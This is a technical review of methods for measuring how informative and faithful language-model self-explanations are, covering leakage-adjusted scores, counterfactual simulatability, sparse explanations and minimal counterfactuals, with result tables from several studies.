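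In 2020 Xu and colleagues defined a version of information for such readers, often called usable information. A family of predictors, V, represents the reader. It might contain every network that someone could produce by training a particular language model. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | B) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(y | b)

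The usable information in an explanation R, for a reader who already has B, is the fall in this uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *REV* to score free-text explanations. Their B is an empty explanation that only combines the question with the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained two copies of T5, a Google language model, to predict the answer, the first from B alone and the second from B and the explanation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second copy's probability for the answer to the first's. With base-2 logarithms, an explanation that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 scores one bit.

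REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as crowdworkers who judged how much information the explanations added. But it measures how much an explanation supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. GPT-3 answered 77% of a set of common-sense questions correctly and LaMDA, an older Google model, answered 59%, yet their chains of thought had similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99). REV also doesn't test whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. For example, "Cold slows decay" supports the answer "refrigerator" even if the model never used that fact.

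### Explanations that give away the answer

A reader can often predict an answer because the explanation restates it. Researchers call this leakage, and it reveals nothing about how the model decides. REV's empty explanation already contains the answer, which is meant to correct for leakage, but *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that this doesn't always work. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the sentence "The answer is True" (or False) had an average REV score of 0.147, while lists of relevant facts compiled by people scored −0.038.

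An earlier method starts from simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a small T5 model as the reader, or simulator. It predicts each answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, that explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

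gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten don't leak and lower it by 10. The overall gain is 26 points, but the LAS score is only 10 because it gives the ten non-leaking explanations the same total weight as the 90 leaking ones.

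The adjustment made a large difference. Hase and colleagues trained one model to answer common-sense questions and then explain its answers. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the model's answers from these explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers from human-written explanations. But the LAS scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people.

Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. By their estimate, human explanations leaked the answer 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. This is a problem for LAS because the few non-leaking explanations determine half the score. Jiang and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks. LAS also doesn't remove the leak from leaking explanations, so a bare restatement of the answer can still produce a gain in that group.

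RORA, Jiang and colleagues' own method, is designed to make the reader ignore the leak. A small model identifies words that give away the answer, and a second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The researchers then train the reader to predict the correct answer from all the versions, which discourages it from relying on the rewritten words. "The answer is True" scored only 0.038, compared with 0.115 for the human-compiled facts, and adding the sentence to those facts barely changed their score (0.119). This score, too, measures how well an explanation supports an answer, not whether it describes how a model reached that answer.

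### Predicting answers to changed inputs

A more direct way to deal with leakage is to ask the reader to predict the model's answer to a different input. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", and anyone can check by asking it. The reader couldn't infer this from an explanation that only repeated "yes, eagles can fly".

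Researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to StrategyQA questions and their choices between pairs of replies to online posts. Language models then wrote related questions, and crowdworkers inferred from each explanation how the model that wrote it would answer them. The researchers left out questions that the explanation didn't settle. For the rest, the crowdworkers' inferences matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. Explanations given before the answer were not much better than those given afterwards.

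GPT-4 once wrote that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then wrote that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. The first explanation is plausible, and in general plausibility didn't correlate with how accurately people could use an explanation to predict the model's other answers. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

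An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret unless we know how well people would have done without the explanations. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of the related questions, a reader who always guesses "yes" does equally well.

### How much explanations improve prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made yes/no predictions or binary choices on seven datasets and explained each answer. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

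Five language models served as readers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these were also among the 18. Each reader saw an original case, the explaining model's answer to it and a related case, and predicted that model's answer to the related case, once without the explanation and once with it.

The choice of related cases matters because random word insertions can be irrelevant to the decision, and cases written by a language model can be implausible or too remote. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues instead took related cases from the datasets. They grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and paired each case with a real one that differed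 in at most two features. They made sure that each of the two possible answers was correct for some of the related cases. For the moral dilemmas, which have no fixed features, they paired scenarios with the same types of characters in different numbers. This gave 1,000 pairs per dataset.

If a₀ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and a₁ is their accuracy with it, the two measures are

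gain = a₁ − a₀

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The normalised gain is the fall in the error rate divided by the error rate without explanations. This is the share of errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the error rate falls from 30% to 22%, and the normalised gain is 8/30, or 27%. If accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, the normalised gain is 8/10, or 80%.

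The table gives results for the smallest and largest model in each family, along with Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest score of all. Accuracies are averages over the five readers.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
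| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Across all 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by more points than Gemini 3 Flash's, but removed a smaller share of the errors, because the readers made more errors about Pro to begin with.

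Larger models gave more informative explanations in some families but not in others. The normalised gain rose with every increase in size in the Qwen family, but Gemma's peaked at 4 billion parameters. The proprietary families showed no clear trend, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%) scored higher than the larger Opus 4.5. More reasoning brought a small improvement for Sonnet 4.5 and no improvement for GPT-5.2. For the Qwen models, explanations written for users were more informative than the chains of thought, which were more than five times as long.

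Even with the best explanations, about two thirds of the prediction errors remained. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit by running two models repeatedly. A reader who knew each model's most common answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the actual 35.6% and 34.9%.

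### Do the explanations contain self-knowledge?

A reader might benefit from any sensible discussion of a case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded reader models from the same families as the explaining models.

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation (%) | Normalised gain, another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
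|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every model family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a related employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five readers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

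But the differences are small. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of what the readers learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. It may have been general knowledge about which features matter in such cases.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to "privileged access", meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They note that the difference also appears in the Gemma models, which don't write out separate reasoning that they could consult when explaining. However, a model could have this advantage without observing its own decision. If GPT-5.2 generally associates being a new employee with being likely to leave, that association could shape both its predictions and its explanations. Asking each model why employees generally leave, without showing it a case, would help to separate these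 possibilities.

Some of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the readers. When the model's answer was the same for both cases, readers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time, depending on the reader. With the explanation, this fell to 12–20%. Mayne and colleagues take this as a reason to give more weight to the accuracy readers reach with explanations. It could equally mean that part of the gain has little to do with the explanations' content, and that a warning that the model rarely changes its answer would also have helped.

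### Good predictions from incomplete explanations

Mayne and colleagues present the normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour. But the gain measures what a particular reader learns, which is closer to informativeness. The two can differ, since a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader.

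An explanation can also be very informative while omitting a cause. Suppose readers predict a loan model's decisions with 70% accuracy before seeing any explanations. The explanations then describe every influence except religion, which changes the decision in 4% of related applications. A reader who applied them perfectly would reach 96% accuracy, a normalised gain of 26/30, or 87%, which is far higher than any score in the table. The positive results are therefore compatible with the omissions that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

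Some explanations also do harm, which averages don't show. For roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but their definition can include cases where the readers were already wrong, so some may just have been unhelpful.

The results varied even more by subject. Across all models, the normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B the figure on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so its explanations made readers worse at predicting its choices. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, explanations from Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B had normalised gains of 9.4% and 2.9%. These low gains suggest that explanations may be least informative where a model has reasons that people would object to. The income data don't fit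 that pattern, though, because misleading explanations became more common with changes to a person's education or occupation but not with changes to race, sex or age.

A model's stated confidence gave some indication of how much to rely on its explanation. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised readers' accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 at medium confidence and 2.9 at low. The other proprietary models' explanations also produced larger gains at high confidence than at medium. Across all the models, confident answers were not correct more often, so correctness does not explain the larger gains.

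Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average, so it may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They argue only that self-explanations contain useful information and should not be discarded, and their results support this.

### Human readers

All the readers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were language models, and the gain depended on which one did the reading. The three open models gained 11 to 12 points from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which predicted better to begin with, gained only about 5. Normalising doesn't remove the difference, since the explanations eliminated about a third of the open models' errors but less than a quarter of the other two's. (The open models also made predictions on more cases, so the comparison isn't exact.)

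Mayne and colleagues reply that such shifts don't matter for comparing models, because the five readers ranked the 18 models similarly. That is a good answer if the aim is to rank explanations, but it doesn't settle how much a doctor or a loan applicant would learn from one. Mayne and colleagues themselves call for more research on the readers.

Studies with people give mixed evidence about whether a language model can stand in for a human reader. In Chen and colleagues' study of related questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied about as well as people agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with people on StrategyQA was 0.486, and people's agreement with one another was 0.504. On the choices between replies, the scores were 0.296 and 0.265. These scores also show that people often disagreed about what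 an explanation implied. The task was to decide what follows from an explanation, so the results don't show how well people would have predicted without one.

Hase and colleagues compared people with a T5 simulator, though only on the original inputs. Three of them predicted the answers in 600 cases, some with human-written explanations and others with explanations by one of their models. Explanations corrected a wrong prediction in 105 cases and made a right one wrong in 57, a net gain of 8 points. T5's net gain on the same cases was about 12 points, and the correlation between the human and T5 results for individual cases was only 0.29. People were also better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, by an average of 13 points. A test in which language models predict other language models could therefore overstate what a person would learn.

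The three human simulators were experts who had designed the measure, and the models they studied are long out of date. Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate the quality of explanations. The ratings had little relation to whether an explanation improved the simulator's predictions, and the best predictor of a high rating was leakage. People may therefore be poor judges of how much they have learned from an explanation, so it is important to test their predictions instead of asking for their opinion. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Mayne and colleagues' comparison, but have people predict current models' answers to related cases with and without the explanations.

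## Do self-explanations leave out what did not matter?

People can focus on only a few points at once, so a long explanation may leave them less informed than a short one. Kunz and Kuhlmann, drawing on research into how people explain things, note that readers rarely expect a complete list of causes. One or two are enough if the selection reflects how much each cause mattered. When someone asks why eating less beef helps the climate, methane from cattle is a good answer. Land use and deforestation are reasonable additions, but the electricity for cattle fences matters so little that mentioning it would only distract.

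An explanation can be brief by naming few factors, using few words or, if it is a counterfactual, making only small changes to the input. Researchers have tested these separately, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The counterfactual "This house would be worth over $1.5 million with ten times the floor area" is short and changes only one feature, but it may change that feature far more than necessary.

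### Limiting the number of factors

XAI methods usually limit the number of factors in one of two ways. An analyst can fix the number in advance, as Pawar and colleagues did when they asked language models for three factors, or the method can apply a penalty that grows with the number of factors it selects. A fixed number makes explanations predictable, but it is the same whether a decision depended on one factor or ten. A penalty lets the number vary, but someone has to decide how strong to make it.

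Bassan and colleagues built a penalty into the training of a self-explaining network instead of searching for small sufficient sets after training. They had good reason, since they prove that the smallest set is hard to find or even to approximate. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, no fast method can guarantee a set much better than the entire input, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

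For each input x, their network outputs a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then processes the input a second time, with other values in place of the features it didn't select. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

L_pred is low when the predictions match the correct labels. L_faith is low when the prediction on the altered input matches the prediction on the original. L_card is the sum of the feature scores, so it penalizes selecting more features. Without this term, the network could select everything, because the full input is always sufficient. The weights λ and ξ set the balance, and raising ξ gives smaller but less reliable explanations.

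The table compares this network with SIS, a method that searches for small sufficient sets in an ordinary trained network. "Sufficient" is the share of test cases in which the selection kept the prediction the same.

| Data | Type of sufficiency | Trained network: input selected (%) | Trained network: sufficient (%) | SIS: input selected (%) | SIS: sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Robust | 1.42 | 99.28 | 2.35 | 98.08 |
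| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Robust | 12.99 | 90.43 | 0.87 | 84.64 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Robust | 0.46 | 80.88 | 0.15 | 77.32 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Baseline | 28.96 | 98.05 | 22.57 | 97.89 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Probabilistic | 49.70 | 95.67 | 22.57 | 88.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Baseline | 39.00 | 95.88 | 12.74 | 49.29 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Probabilistic | 53.69 | 95.35 | 12.74 | 44.84 |

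The trained network's selections were more often sufficient in every row, and it produced them in a fraction of a second, while SIS took over four minutes per ImageNet photograph. Accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet and by under 2% on the other datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the trained network, because its training included partly replaced inputs and the ordinary networks' training did not.

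The selections were tiny for some images but not for text. In a 200-word review, 29% would be 58 words. The figures near 50% may not reflect what the task required. In a separate test on MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that the selected share settled at 50% when the penalty was close to zero, probably because the scores started at random values around the threshold. The penalty may therefore have had little effect on text when random words replaced the unselected ones.

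The network selected only 0.65% of each MNIST image, or about five of 784 pixels, when random values replaced the rest, and these pixels were sufficient 99% of the time. Five pixels can't show a person the shape of a digit. The network might have learned to encode its prediction in its choice of pixels, like the sentiment classifier that highlights a comma for every positive text. The results don't show whether it did, but the three losses would not discourage it.

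### How selective are language models?

Language models don't usually have a penalty of this kind. Kunz and Kuhlmann studied how selective the models' explanations are, using GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions that seemed to call for an explanation. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. According to the results table, 79 of these explanations listed contributing factors, although the text of the paper gives 61. In the table, such lists were common for factual questions (64 of 81) and uncommon for mathematics (4 of 19), where an explanation can often give the full reasoning.

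Kunz and Kuhlmann count these lists as selective, but the raters only answered whether an explanation listed contributing factors. They didn't record what it left out or whether the omitted factors mattered less. The explanations also give reasons why an answer is true, such as a roboticist's achievements, which may not be why GPT-4 chose that roboticist. So the study shows that GPT-4 gives some of the reasons, much as people do, but not that it picks the ones that mattered most.

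Tests that include a factor known not to matter provide better evidence. The models in Freedman and Toni's study almost never named such a factor. In Siegel and colleagues' tests, however, when the prompt asked for a comprehensive explanation, models mentioned more of the words that had made no difference.

### Explaining a decision with one word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, took sparsity to its limit by training models to explain a prediction with a single word. They used two open models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. For each word w in a text x, they replaced the word with a "redacted" marker and measured how far the model's probability for its own prediction ŷ fell:

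influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w redacted)

The models then learned to give the most influential word as the explanation. In one format they named the word, in another they redacted it from the text, and in a third they replaced it with a word that suggested a different label. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit changed the model's prediction in a new session.

When the models labelled short social media posts positive or negative, training raised the 13B model's pass rate from 14.0% to 25.5% for named words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redactions and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacements. Training on the correct labels instead brought almost no improvement, so the gains came from learning to explain. But when the 7B model classified news by topic, training it to explain lowered its pass rate for named words from 24.8% to 19.9%.

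Pass rates of 20% to 25% are better than they look, because redacting one word can't achieve much more. With only two labels, if redacting any single word changes the prediction, redacting the most influential one should change it too. On a sample of 1,000 training posts, redacting that word changed the prediction 34.2% of the time for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model. For about two thirds of the posts, no single-word redaction would have passed, however accurate the model's self-explanation. Removing one feature can't change the loan approval either, because the loan has two sufficient reasons and at least one would remain intact.

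Doi and colleagues also let the models use as many words as they liked. When the 13B model named words in the posts, its pass rate was then 23.4% without the one-word training and 43.5% with it. Naming more words makes the test easier, so they also compared explanations with the same number of words. The trained models did consistently better only when they named words, not when they redacted or replaced them. The training also carried over best to other tasks when the models named words, with gains of 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics.

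### Counterfactuals that change too much or too little

A counterfactual is minimal if no smaller change would have altered the output. Checking this requires the nearest input that gets a different output, which is impractical to find for ordinary text because there are endless possible edits. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem by using tasks small enough to run the model on every possible input:

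- Income: whether a person earns over $50,000, given their age and education (1,920 inputs).
- House prices: whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs).
- Heart disease: whether a patient has it, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs).

They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Each model made a prediction, then revised the input to try to reverse that prediction. As in Madsen and colleagues' tests, the model judged the revised input in a new session. The revised input, called a counterfactual, is valid if the prediction changes.

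To measure minimality, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which expresses each feature's change as a share of that feature's range and averages these shares. If x is the original input, x′ the model's counterfactual and x* the nearest input that gets the opposite prediction, then

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, two bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million, and that increasing the floor area to 4,500 square feet is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Floor areas in the dataset range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is ¼ × 1,500/9,500, or 0.04. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.71 and the excess is 0.67.

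Excess distance depends on the total size of the changes, not on how many features change. Moving one of the four features across its whole range counts the same as moving all four by a quarter of their ranges. A counterfactual with a low excess distance is therefore close to minimal but not necessarily sparse.

When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it usually went far past the point where the prediction changed. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house 46% of the time, a valid answer that reveals almost nothing about how it values houses.

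When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction and explained how they would measure it, average validity on the income task fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The table shows the percentage of all inputs for which each model found a minimal counterfactual.

| Model | Income: any change | Income: smallest change | Houses: any change | Houses: smallest change | Heart disease: any change | Heart disease: smallest change |
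|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 31.5 | 0.00 | 9.94 | 0.15 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.33 | 8.80 | 0.00 | 7.31 | 0.00 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.89 | 3.94 | 0.06 | 11.6 | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 19.7 | 4.22 | 0.19 | 13.2 | 0.42 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.95 | 20.7 | 0.00 | 9.50 | 0.00 | 9.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.7 | 31.1 | 0.00 | 11.2 | 0.00 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.27 | 26.2 | 0.00 | 23.9 | 0.00 | 17.5 |

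The average rose from 2.89% to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task. On the income task, the two DeepSeek models found the minimal counterfactual less often when the prompt asked for it.

With the second prompt, o3's valid counterfactuals had an average excess distance of 0.01 to 0.02, depending on the task. These low averages are less impressive than they seem because they include only the valid counterfactuals, about 40% of the total. The excess can't be larger than the change, so a model that always makes tiny changes will have a tiny excess whenever a change is valid. Tiny changes are valid mostly for inputs that were already close to the boundary between the two predictions.

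For a reader, a counterfactual that changes the input too little is a more serious error than one that changes it too much. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and explains that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If the model's true threshold is 125, this explanation is correct, but the patient may aim for a lower blood pressure than necessary. If the explanation had given 130 instead, it would be false, and a patient who got down to 130 would still get a high-risk prediction.

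### Why models miss the boundary

The trade-off between validity and minimality persisted across several changes to the experiment. With Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, validity fell from 100% to between 11.9% and 15.2% under four measures of distance. Twenty rewordings of each prompt didn't produce counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal, and neither did making the model's output more random. The tests of distance and wording used only one model, on the task where the two prompts gave the most different results, so they don't show that the pattern is equally stable for other models or tasks.

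Mayne and colleagues examined three possible causes. The first was that a model's predictions might vary too much between runs to have a clear boundary. They reworded the income question 50 times and had Llama 3.3 70B answer each version. Its predictions were stable except near the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

Models might also be unable to calculate the distances. To check, the researchers gave each model a house and asked which of four others was closest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The reasoning models scored at least 98.65%. One of them, o3, scored 100% but still couldn't reliably find valid and minimal counterfactuals. For the other models, which scored between 58% and 72%, poor arithmetic could be part of the problem.

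The remaining possibility was that models don't predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices, the model never explicitly tried to work out its own answer. It often wrote about the boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. Telling it to predict its own answers and revise its proposal accordingly raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34% and slightly increased the excess distance. So failing to attempt self-prediction can't be the whole explanation. The model's self-predictions were often wrong, perhaps because standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would answer in another session.

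These models date from 2024 and 2025. Studies disagree about whether larger models do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. The share of valid counterfactuals rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters tended to do better than larger versions of the same models. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as 1 billion parameters, which may struggle to edit a text at all.

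Larger models' edits were only slightly closer to the original text. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness as follows:

closeness = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

They acknowledge that a high closeness score doesn't show that an edit is minimal. In a 500-word review, changing 20 words gives a closeness of 0.96 even if changing two would have been enough. When they had the model identify the reasons for its prediction before editing the text, its edits were smaller but changed the prediction less often. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

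### Checking several candidates

The simplest remedy for invalid counterfactuals is to discard them. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking each counterfactual for validity and tailoring the prompt to the task. In their follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, the researchers sample varied candidates from the model, run the model on each, and keep those that change the prediction. This method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, and they give a formula for estimating how many tries it will take.

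A simple calculation shows why a few tries can be enough. If each try is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one valid counterfactual in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.4, at least one of five independent tries succeeds 92% of the time. But the 40% validity that o3 achieved with small edits is an average over inputs. For an input far from the decision boundary, small edits might almost never work, and more tries would not help much.

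Checking that a counterfactual is valid also doesn't make it minimal. The largest possible house would pass the check every time. Mayne and colleagues note that earlier work on self-generated counterfactuals had not addressed minimality. The procedure could be extended to keep the valid candidate closest to the original. That candidate's distance from the original would be an upper limit on the minimal distance, and checking more candidates could only lower this limit. However, as the procedure checks more candidates, the explanation depends more on testing the model from outside, as in conventional XAI, and less on the model's self-knowledge.

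### Cutting the number of words

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, studied brevity in the ordinary sense of using fewer words. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a given purpose. Let X be a question, Y its correct answer and Z an explanation. The best explanation maximises

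I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalises detail copied from the question. The weight β sets how strongly to compress. Researchers can't calculate these quantities for commercial language models, so Zahedzadeh and Bahrak used simpler measures instead.

Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.1, answered 2,590 multiple-choice science questions and explained their answers. Each model then rewrote its explanations under nine length limits, which required cuts of 10% to 90%. The same small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read each explanation with the question and its four options, and assigned a probability to each option. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak define sufficiency as the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They hid option letters and any answer text copied into the explanations, to avoid giving away the answer, and repeated the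 experiment in Persian.

The paper concludes that concise explanations often remain sufficient, although shortening them heavily reduces performance. But the scorer already gave the correct answer a high probability without any explanation. The table shows results for full-length explanations.

| Source of explanation | English sufficiency (%) | Change from no explanation (points) | Persian sufficiency (%) | Change from no explanation (points) |
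|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.71 | | 72.82 | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.18 | +5.47 | 79.18 | +6.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.05 | +2.34 | 74.77 | +1.95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.76 | +6.05 | 75.81 | +2.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.74 | +5.03 | 78.08 | +5.26 |
| Command R | 81.81 | +1.10 | 66.12 | −6.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87.32 | +6.61 | 76.60 | +3.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 86.18 | +5.47 | 71.63 | −1.19 |

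In English, sufficiency was about 81% with no explanation, and full explanations added only 1 to 7 points. A high score after shortening is therefore weak evidence that the remaining text contributes anything. In Persian, two models' full explanations scored lower than no explanation. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak describe Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku as holding up well in Persian because their scores stayed above 66% after a 90% cut, but 66% is well below the 72.82% baseline for no explanation.

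The baseline itself looks odd, however. When the scorer prefers a wrong option, its probability for the correct one can't exceed 50%. Without explanations, it chose correctly on 47.85% of the Persian questions, so the highest possible average is

0.4785 × 100% + 0.5215 × 50% = 73.9%

A result of 72.82% would mean that the scorer gave one option almost all the probability whenever it was right, and split the probability almost evenly between two options whenever it was wrong. This is implausible, so there may be an error in the baseline. If the true figure is lower, the explanations helped more than the table shows. English accuracy rose from 71.17% without explanations to between 85.00% and 90.74% with them, which is slight evidence that they did. But Zahedzadeh and Bahrak don't make clear whether the higher figures are the scorer's accuracy or that of the models giving the explanations.

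Even with a correct baseline, the score would not show whether an explanation is sufficient for the model's own decision. Suppose a model wrongly chooses option B and accurately explains why. If that explanation leads the scorer to choose B too, the explanation gets a low score because the correct answer is C. A misleading explanation that pointed to C would score higher. Nguyen and colleagues' SCSuff avoids this problem by comparing the model's outputs with one another, whether or not they are correct.

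The word limits are also a poor measure of sparsity. A model can meet a limit by dropping factors or by describing the same factors more briefly, and Zahedzadeh and Bahrak didn't count the factors. They report the limits they set but not how long the models' explanations were. They did find that sufficiency could drop noticeably even when a shortened explanation stayed very close in meaning to the original. Checking that a summary means the same as the original may therefore not be enough to show that it still supports the answer.

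### What a short explanation can hide

Short explanations are riskier when the reader oversees the model. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that an explanation can give a false impression of fairness if it leaves out a harmful factor. This could happen even if a model's estimate of each factor's effect were exact. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, religion changed few loan decisions, so an explanation limited to the factors with the largest average effects would almost always leave it out. But for the applicants whose decision did change, religion was the only difference between approval and rejection.

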